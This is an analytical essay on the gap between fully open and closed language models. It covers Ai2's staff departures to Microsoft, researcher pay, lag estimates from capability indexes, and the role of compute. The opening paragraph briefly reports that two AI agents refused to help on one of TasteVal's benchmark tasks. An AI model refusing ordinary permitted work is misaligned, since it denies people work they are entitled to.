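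AI agents can also refuse to help, as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both did on one of TasteVal's eight tasks. Access can end suddenly, as it did when Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026. Open-weight models avoid this risk, but the best open-weight agent in PostTrainBench, GLM-5, averaged 13.9, less than the base models scored when given a few worked examples. The software around the model may partly explain this low score. GLM-5 ran in a public program called OpenCode, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 7.7, compared with 19.7 in OpenAI's own program. Better public software could therefore make open-weight agents much more useful.

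## The hiring of the Olmo team and the price of frontier researchers

AI agents have not yet made experienced researchers cheap to hire. In spring 2026 Microsoft hired at least ten people from Ai2, including the core of the team that made the Olmo models. That team had published nearly everything it did, so Microsoft could already download the data, code and recipes for free. It evidently wanted something the downloads did not provide. That could be tacit knowledge, or Microsoft may just have needed more staff and preferred to hire an existing team.

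### Ten people leave Ai2

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 told its staff of about 200 that Ali Farhadi, its chief executive since 2023, was stepping down. Farhadi wanted to do research on the largest models, for which companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing power. Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, told the Seattle news site GeekWire that a nonprofit would find it very difficult to work on models of that size. Board members therefore needed to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money.

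Later that month GeekWire reported that Farhadi was going to Microsoft with three colleagues: Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led Olmo; Ranjay Krishna, who had led Ai2's Molmo models for images and text; and Sophie Lebrecht, who had been chief operating officer. In May GeekWire named six more: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. Microsoft confirmed that they had joined its Superintelligence team, whose work includes post-training. Microsoft had announced the team in November 2025 to catch up in building advanced models, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) reported that Farhadi was leading the team by August.

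Ai2's funding was changing at the same time. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who started Ai2, arranged before his death. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with grants for specific proposals, and that they expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building general models. The fund replied that Ai2's mission was the same and that the fund's own plans were still under development. Even so, people who wanted to train large models had a reason to look elsewhere, whatever Microsoft offered. The case shows that Microsoft wanted the people it hired, but GeekWire's reports don't say how much it offered them.

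Nathan Lambert, who had organised much of Ai2's post-training, left in June. He did not join a frontier company, though he wrote in Interconnects that he had come very close. He credits the success of Tülu 3, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 to the whole team, and thinks it would be incredibly hard to repeat over such a long period. Some of his own contribution was coordination. While working on the post-training of Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, he sent 40 percent more messages on Ai2's chat system than anyone else there. A new team can read the decisions that came out of those conversations in a published recipe, but it still has to discuss and coordinate its own work.

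Lambert's career is also evidence that people can learn this work quickly. He began his doctorate in 2017 planning to study tiny mechanical devices, then switched to AI, and learned about language models only in 2023. By the summer of 2024 he was gathering people for Tülu 3. He thinks he rose so fast partly because more senior scientists had moved to closed companies and left room for others. But he already knew reinforcement learning when he started on language models and, like Marin's newcomers, had experienced colleagues.

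### What Ai2 produced afterwards

The departures are a partial test of whether a written record can preserve an organization's ability to train good models. If the data, code and reports contained most of what the team knew, the remaining staff should have been able to keep making them.

On 30 November Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with the training data, the code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. *Introducing Olmicro* describes a training recipe with the same three stages as Olmo 3's. The largest model averaged 56.5 on Ai2's benchmarks. SmolLM3 3B, a Hugging Face model of similar size, averaged 56.7 but was trained on more than twice as many tokens. Among the models whose training compute Ai2 could estimate, only the Falcon-H1 family did better with a similar amount of compute.

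Ai2 also fitted a trend line to the scores of the four smaller models, and the line predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. A team that no longer understood its own recipe would probably not get such regular results. In the same week, Ai2 released a research agent with 4 billion parameters (*Introducing DR Tulu 2*) and new image models with 4 and 8 billion parameters (*Molmo 3*).

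These models are much easier to train than the ones that made the team valuable. Olmicro's largest model took about 8.5 × 10²² FLOP by the simple formula, less than a tenth as much as the larger Olmo 3. It trained for about a week on 128 chips, which would cost about $43,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The smallest model trained for a day on eight chips. A team can afford to repeat runs of this size when they go wrong, so these runs don't show whether it could manage one that it could afford only once.

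The next Olmo will be a better test. In October Ai2 said that it was already pre-training the model, which is a mixture-of-experts model that combines attention with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer keeps a compact running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token, which saves memory on long texts. Ai2 had already combined attention with recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid, a smaller model that matched the MMLU score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with 49 percent fewer training tokens. The mixture-of-experts design and the recurrent layers are both major changes from Olmo 3, so the remaining staff cannot simply rerun the old recipe.

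Even a success would not prove that the documents were enough, because some people who knew the work stayed at Ai2 or returned. Noah Smith, a senior research director, stayed. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, returned and is now a research lead on Olmo, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). By March, around the time the departures began, Ai2 had also introduced Olmo Hybrid, on which Olmicro builds. In Collins's terms, Ai2 lost many of the people who had built the laser but kept a working laser and some of its builders.

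If the next Olmo is disappointing, the result would be just as hard to interpret, because the cause could be lost skill, a smaller share of the budget or an ambitious new design. Ai2 is better funded than the departures might suggest. It has a five-year, $152 million project backed by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, and a new computing cluster that began operating in May. But some of its other new money is for applied work. In November, Google gave it about $5 million to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*).

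The departing researchers' most useful knowledge may be about experiments that failed. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82 percent of a training effort goes into exploratory work and 18 percent into the final model. At that ratio, a project with a $1 million final run costs about $5.6 million in total. Ai2 publishes more of this exploratory work than almost anyone, but not all of it.

Researchers also have to judge when to stop adjusting a model. In *OLMo 2 1B training lessons*, Lambert recalls that the team did not know whether its 1-billion-parameter base model was good enough, because its benchmark scores were mostly mediocre. They thought they had to keep adjusting it with techniques that suit small models. Lambert could describe this doubt afterwards, but a newcomer with the same scores would have had to make the same judgement without knowing how the model would turn out.

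### What companies reportedly pay

Researchers' pay drew wide attention in the summer of 2025, when Meta was recruiting for its superintelligence group. In late June Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had hired four OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. The same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was being dishonest. He said that only a few people in leadership roles could get very large sums, and that these were not simple signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who had just moved from OpenAI to Meta, called the $100 million bonus "fake news".

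The best-known individual case is that of Matt Deitke, a former Ai2 researcher who worked on Molmo before helping to found the start-up Vercept. The New York Times reported that Deitke, then 24, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta and accepted about $250 million after meeting Mark Zuckerberg. That comes to about $62.5 million a year, much of it presumably in shares. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the talks, and Meta has not published the terms.

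Ai2's job advertisement *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* offers $159,650 to a postdoctoral researcher who will adapt models such as Olmo to data on brain cells. Deitke's reported pay is almost 400 times as much. The two jobs differ in seniority and purpose, so the ratio exaggerates what a typical researcher could gain by leaving Ai2.

Other figures need even more care:

| Figure | Where it comes from | How reliable it is |
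|---|---|---|
| $159,650 a year for a postdoctoral researcher | Ai2's advertisement | Confirmed |
| About $1.5 million in shares per OpenAI employee in 2025 | Wall Street Journal, from figures shown to investors | Reported average for all staff |
| $250 million over four years for Deitke | New York Times | Reported by unnamed sources |
| $100 million signing bonuses at Meta | Altman | Disputed by Meta and by a recruit |
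| Up to $1.5 billion over six years for Andrew Tulloch, a start-up founder | Wall Street Journal | Meta called the description inaccurate |
| $2.7 billion from Google to Character.AI, which brought back Noam Shazeer | Wall Street Journal | Reported, but also paid for a licence and bought out investors |

The confirmed figure is by far the smallest. The larger ones also mix salary with shares, whose value can change greatly before a recruit can sell them. A recruit whose package depends on staying for four years or meeting targets may receive much less than the headline amount.

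### Group moves and trade secrets

Expensive recruits do not always stay. In June 2026 Shazeer, who was helping to lead Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI less than two years after the Character.AI deal. John Jumper, who had led Google's protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in the same week (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Shazeer co-invented the transformer, but its design is public, so Google and OpenAI must have wanted his future work, his judgement or what he knew of unpublished research.

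Microsoft also lost experienced people a few months after it hired Ai2's. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) says the company moved his research group of about 50 people into Microsoft AI, the division that includes the Superintelligence team. Langford then left, and the group's other founding leaders seem to have decided to do the same. He objected that the division cared about scale and data but not about new methods, and he could not get his group's ideas adopted. His account is one side of a dispute, but it suggests that Microsoft did not value all research talent equally and that higher pay would not necessarily have kept these people.

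Langford also knew of at least four separate efforts to develop pipelines for building models, including his own group's. Microsoft employees could download Megatron-LM, TorchTitan or Olmo's code like anyone else, but Langford writes that a well-formed pipeline still takes substantial effort. This helps explain why a company might pay for a team that already had one working.

When employees move, companies may accuse them of taking secrets. California does not enforce most agreements that stop people from working for competitors, so companies there have to rely on trade-secret law. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, for allegedly copying confidential files. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI was recruiting xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the case against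 OpenAI because xAI had not shown misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to revise its complaint.

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. While involved with technology companies in China, Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in large clusters.

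These cases concern knowledge that employees could copy as files. They are good evidence that some of a frontier company's advantage is written down but unpublished. However, they are a poor guide to how much of the advantage is written down, because a company cannot easily sue a former employee over their good judgement.

### What high pay proves

Large computing budgets can produce very high pay even if the best researchers are only slightly better than the next best, so a $250 million package does not prove that hardly anyone can train a frontier model. Suppose a company plans to spend $10 billion on computing power. A researcher who makes training 1 percent more efficient saves it $100 million. If the next candidate would have saved 0.9 percent, the better one is worth only $10 million more to a company choosing between them. With a budget of $1 billion, the same difference in skill is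 worth $1 million. Pay could therefore rise tenfold as budgets grow without researchers becoming any scarcer.

*The Economics of Superstars* (Sherwin Rosen, 1981) explains why small differences in talent can lead to huge differences in income when one person's work can reach a very large market. A slightly better singer can sell recordings to everyone, and a company can similarly use a better training method on every chip it owns. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier applied a related idea to chief executives. They calculated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016 percent, but that this was enough to justify much higher pay in a very large company.

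Langford argues for research in the same way. He cites experiments suggesting that one new design might perform as well as an ordinary model twice its size, and asks what halving the cost would be worth to an industry whose investments are approaching a trillion dollars. Few ideas save that much, and a company cannot know in advance which recruit will have such an idea. Some of the largest offers may be mistakes, because the company that most overestimates a person is likely to make the highest bid.

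The small-gains argument still requires qualified people to be somewhat scarce. If 10,000 available people could all deliver the same 1 percent, the company would hire the cheapest of them. So high pay suggests that companies see differences among candidates, but it doesn't show how many people could do the job almost as well.

Several other motives could produce the same offers, and each implies something different about what happens next:

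| Motive | What to expect if it is important | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Skill that nobody has written down | Recruits remain valuable for years, especially if their colleagues come too | Microsoft hired a team whose methods were public |
| Unpublished results | Pay is highest for people fresh from a leading company and falls as their knowledge ages | Meta recruited from OpenAI, but also hired Deitke |
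| Small gains on huge budgets | Pay rises with spending on computing power | Both have risen, along with share prices |
| Keeping people from rivals | Companies pay some people not to work | Google DeepMind reportedly did this in Britain |
| Impressing investors | Companies publicise hires and cut offers when markets fall | Little, since most figures came from leaks |

The hiring of Deitke and the Olmo team helps distinguish paying for skill from paying for secrets. Ai2 had published the data and methods behind their best-known work, and they had not come directly from a frontier company, so Meta and Microsoft could hardly have been paying mainly for another company's unpublished results. Meta could plausibly have hired the four researchers from OpenAI for either reason.

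Payments to people who are not working are the clearest sign that companies have motives other than buying skill. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some British staff to agreements that kept them from joining competitors for up to a year, while it continued to pay them. The company may have wanted to weaken its rivals or to wait until the employees' knowledge was out of date. Skill in running experiments should last longer than a year, so the time limit makes more sense as a way to protect recent results, although British courts would probably not enforce a much longer ban anyway.

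OpenAI's reported average of $1.5 million in shares suggests that something other than rare training skill explains the high pay, because the average includes employees in sales, law and administration who have never trained a model. Much of it probably reflects the rapid growth in OpenAI's value. Closed companies may also have to pay researchers extra for giving up the chance to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers to biologists and found that employers offered lower wages when they let scientists take part in open research. A researcher could therefore earn more by moving from Ai2 to a closed company without being any more skilled.

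Research on teams is better evidence of tacit knowledge than the pay figures are. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, followed top Wall Street stock analysts who changed employers. On average the analysts' performance fell and stayed lower for at least five years, but those who moved with colleagues showed no significant decline. Some of their apparent personal talent evidently depended on their colleagues. This fits Lambert's view of Ai2 and gives Microsoft a good reason to hire ten people together. However, analysts' work is very different from model training, and their rankings depended partly on clients' votes.

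Ordinary hiring would provide better evidence than the most famous offers. If tacit skill is the main obstacle, companies should pay much more for an unknown engineer who has kept a large run going than for an equally able one who has only read about it, even after good logs and code become public. If secrets matter most, the pay difference should shrink within a year or so after an engineer leaves a leading company. Companies' records of individual pay, previous experience and later results could settle this, but they have little reason to publish them.

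## How far fully open models have trailed the frontier

By the rough estimates below, fully open models released since 2025 reached a given level of ability one to two years after the first closed model did. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only a few months, so most of the delay is between open-weight and fully open models. The delay suggests how far behind a team ends up if it works mainly from public knowledge, but fully open teams also have much less computing power, which could explain a large part of the delay.

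### How to measure a lag

To measure a model's lag, take its score and find the first closed model that did at least as well:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model with an equal or higher score

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this rule to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, which averages a model's results on several hard tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so GLM-5.2's lag was 3.4 months. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60, so a short lag doesn't mean that an open model is nearly as good as the best closed one.

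That index suits current models better than old ones. Artificial Analysis replaces its tests as models master them, and models from 2023 do so badly on the newer ones that their order is partly chance. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI is better for comparisons over several years, because two models don't have to take the same tests. It builds on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed to place models and benchmarks on one scale:

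expected score = σ(slope × (model's ability − benchmark's difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Some models have been tested on both an old and a new benchmark, and their results link the two.

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in Epoch AI's table. GPT-5 scores lower, at 150.0, so the first closed model to exceed Kimi's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025 and scores 153.5. Kimi therefore lagged by five months.

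### From BLOOM to Snowball

Fully open models are harder to place. Epoch AI's table lists BLOOM and a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 but gives neither an ECI. Artificial Analysis has no current intelligence score for any of the models tied for the top score in its openness index. The estimates below therefore rely on stand-ins, which are models that have an ECI and that the fully open models roughly matched.

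BLOOM came out in July 2022. HELM, a broad comparison of language models that Stanford researchers published that year, ranked it a little below the original GPT-3 from May 2020, so BLOOM was about 25 months behind.

Ai2 released OLMo 2 32B on 13 March 2025 and called it the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic benchmarks (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-4o mini was then eight months old, but OpenAI had designed it to be cheap, and larger closed models had reached its ECI of 127.0 earlier. The first with a known score was Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, which makes the lag 13 months. GPT-4 Turbo may have reached that level in November 2023, but that version has no ECI. If OLMo 2 had only matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, the lag would have been about two years, because GPT-4 passed that level in March 2023.

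Olmo 3 32B Think followed in November 2025 and nearly matched Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size. That Qwen3 model has no ECI score, but the largest Qwen3 model of April 2025 scores 139.7, and Olmo 3 was presumably no better. OpenAI's o1 became the first closed model to score above 139.7 in December 2024, almost 12 months before Olmo 3. If Olmo 3's true level was between 130 and 136, the first closed model to reach it was o1-preview, 14 months before Olmo 3.

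The most useful case for late 2026 is Marin's Snowball, released in October, which Feuer describes as having "GPT-OSS-level quality". OpenAI released GPT-OSS in two sizes, and the larger has an ECI of 140.8. OpenAI's o1 had passed that score 23 months before Snowball came out.

| Fully open model | Months behind open-weight models | Months open-weight models were behind closed ones | Months behind closed models |
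|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | 2 (OPT-175B) | 23 | 25 (GPT-3) |
| OLMo 2 32B, March 2025 | 8 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 5 | 13 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, November 2025 | About 10 (DeepSeek-R1) | 2 to 4 | 12 to 14 (o1 or o1-preview) |
| Snowball, October 2026 | 17 (DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version) | 6 | 23 (o1) |

The names in brackets are the first open-weight and closed models to reach the same level. Each row uses a single level of ability, so the first two gaps add up to the third.

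The last row is weak evidence that fully open models are falling further behind. Epoch AI's range for the larger GPT-OSS is 135 to 148, which would put Snowball's lag between 17 and 26 months. Snowball also took only about an eighth as much training compute as the larger Olmo 3, and it is only version 0.1. Marin 535B took about 20 times as much compute as Snowball but has no published benchmark results yet, so the best fully open model of 2026 may be missing from the table.

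The lag also depends on which models count as fully open. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 83 for openness, just below the fully open models' 89. In an October lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) called Nemotron the prime example of a release between open-weight and fully open. Counting Nemotron as fully open would probably shorten the lag.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

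Several groups have estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models:

| Published | What it covers | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber abilities, tested by the UK's AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
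| October 2026 | Cyber abilities, tested by Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The British figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and the others from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

These estimates are not directly comparable with the lag table. For the May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the period and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the index. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose from four months to six. The daily method also counts the time between open releases, while the best open-weight model gets older.

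The average difference in ability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. So 8 points don't always correspond to four months. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A team that stayed the same number of points behind would therefore be fewer months behind now than in 2023.

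The rise from three months to four is small, and the later estimate covers only five months. The lags are longer in cyber and furniture assembly, which could mean that open-weight models are weaker outside the most popular benchmarks, but those are only two subjects.

Nathan Lambert, formerly of Ai2, expects the businesses of open and closed model makers to diverge. In his June 2026 Interconnects essay, *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, he argues that people who use coding agents will keep paying much more for the best model because it makes them more productive. OpenAI and Anthropic can use that money to improve the model, its software and the hardware it runs on together. Makers of open models sell into a more competitive market, where prices fall towards cost. He thinks they may eventually stop trying to match Claude and GPT on general benchmarks, either because they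 can't afford to or because customers want cheap models for narrow tasks.

The "exponentials" in the title therefore refer to two economies, and the essay includes no measurements showing that open models' abilities are growing more slowly. Lambert also says the claim that AI-driven research will give closed companies an unassailable lead is overblown. A reader replied that products need closed models for hard reasoning and open ones for routine work, which fits his argument more than it challenges it. In another essay, summarised by 4o4 AI, he was surprised that the closed companies' lead had not grown, given how much more compute they had. But he told Turing Post that he doesn't expect open models ever to catch up.

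If Lambert is right about the money, fully open teams could suffer too. If the makers of open-weight models stopped trying to keep up with the frontier, fully open teams would have fewer new methods to learn and weaker models to distil.

### What distorts these figures

Many comparisons include only models of similar size. Artificial Analysis' *Olmo 3 32B Think* page compares the model only with open-weight models of 4 to 40 billion parameters. Feuer's estimate that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind is also limited to models of similar size, and including open-weight models of any size raises it to 17 months. Comparing models of similar size is useful for judging a team's skill, but it leaves out the advantage of being able to afford a larger model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Olmo 3 is about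 that size, so some of its 12-to-14-month lag probably comes from being small rather than from being fully open.

How far a model appears to trail the frontier can depend heavily on the test. Design for Online's *AllenAI* reports that Olmo 3 32B Think scored 12.1 overall on the Artificial Analysis indexes, with 73.7 in mathematics, 10.5 in coding and 1.5 on tasks for agents. Judged only on contest mathematics, it would seem close to the leading models of the previous year, but on agent tasks it would seem very far behind. In an Interconnects discussion, Florian Brand complained that after every open release some people cite a benchmark that puts the model at the frontier, and others cite one that puts it a year behind.

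Two fully open teams disagree about how their models compare. According to Google's account, Marin 32B tied with Olmo 3's base model on Marin's set of tests, while Interconnects wrote that Olmo 3 surpassed Marin. Both claims may be correct for the tests used.

Leaked test questions can inflate a model's score, and an old test no longer distinguishes models once most of them score near the maximum. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because open-weight developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. Epoch AI's estimate may therefore understate how far open-weight models lag.

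Distillation shortens the lag, but it doesn't show that a team could have done the work alone. Olmo 3's base model performed in the same range as the 14-month-old Qwen 2.5, while the finished model, which used distillation, nearly matched the seven-month-old Qwen3. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the claims of widespread distillation are true, open models are largely benefiting from research that closed companies paid for. A team that depends on a stronger model for its training data also has to wait until that model exists.

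Closed companies don't always release their best models, and outsiders can't measure models they haven't seen, so every published estimate of the lag is too short. The error could grow if, as Lambert expects, the companies delay outside software's access to their best models, partly to prevent distillation.

### How much of the lag is compute

A fully open team usually lacks both the private knowledge and the computing power of a frontier company. A simple calculation shows how long a lag the shortage of compute could cause by itself. Suppose that both sides always know the same methods, and that these methods improve steadily, so each year a given level of ability takes less compute. The poorer team then reaches each level once better methods have made up for its smaller budget:

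lag in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) / log(yearly improvement in efficiency)

Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. With a tenth of the compute, the lag is

12 × log 10 / log 6 ≈ 15 months

That is longer than OLMo 2 32B's entire estimated lag behind closed models. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is assumed to improve. A tenfold shortfall would equal 25 months of progress if efficiency improved only threefold a year, and 12 months if it improved tenfold a year.

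The compute of most closed models is secret, but the formula can be tried on open-weight models. This table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates for them:

| Fully open model | Open-weight model at a similar level | Compute ratio | Lag from the formula | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.1 405B | 32 | 23 months | 8 months |
| Olmo 3 32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 | 8 months | 10 months |
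| Snowball | Larger GPT-OSS | 41 | 25 months | 15 months |

In two of the three cases, the shortage of compute more than accounts for the lag. Taken at face value, this means the fully open teams had no less know-how than those developers and got more out of their compute than the average rate of progress would suggest. Ai2 (2025) likewise reports that OLMo 2 32B cost about a third as much to train as comparable models.

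There are good reasons not to take it at face value, though. Llama 3.1 405B used a lot of compute for its level, since DeepSeek-V3 overtook it on the ECI five months later with far less. If Snowball matched only the smaller GPT-OSS, the ratio falls from 41 to about 5 and the formula gives 10 months, which leaves five months for other causes. The compute figures also leave out the larger models whose outputs the fully open teams trained on. Epoch AI similarly complains that regulations often fail to count the compute developers use for distillation and synthetic data.

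For closed models, the best recent evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. On 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. They included some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders had usually overestimated their compute. Taking 10²⁶ as an upper limit gives the longest lag that compute alone should cause for several open models:

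| Model | Training compute | 10²⁶ divided by this | Longest lag from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 535B (planned) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 37 | 24 months |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 15 | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 10 | 15 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 | 6 months |

Marin's planned total comes from Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). DeepSeek judged V4 to be three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning, far less than 15 months. The Claude models may have used much less than 10²⁶ operations, or DeepSeek may have made unusually good use of its compute. DeepSeek may also have chosen tests that suited V4.

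Kaplan's statement suggests that the final training run matters less than many people had assumed. Meta used more than a third of 10²⁶ operations on a model whose weights it released in 2024. Some of Epoch AI's figures also support this view. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, with an ECI of 147.4, and Alibaba released an open-weight Qwen3 model with an ECI of 145.8. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 100 times as much compute, though it labels that estimate speculative. If compute for the final run explains so little of the frontier companies' lead, more of that lead must come from their methods, data and post-training.

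But developing those methods takes compute too. Kaplan also described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test ideas. An outsider may therefore mistake the results of extra experiments for superior know-how, and the formula can't separate the two. It also assumes that outsiders learn every new method immediately, which is the point in dispute, and that an improvement helps small and large runs equally.

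Marin 535B should soon allow a cleaner comparison with open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's first Kimi K2, from July 2025, took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only slightly more than Marin. Kimi K2 has an ECI of 140.6. If the finished Marin model scores well below that, weaker post-training or data will be a more likely explanation than a smaller final run.
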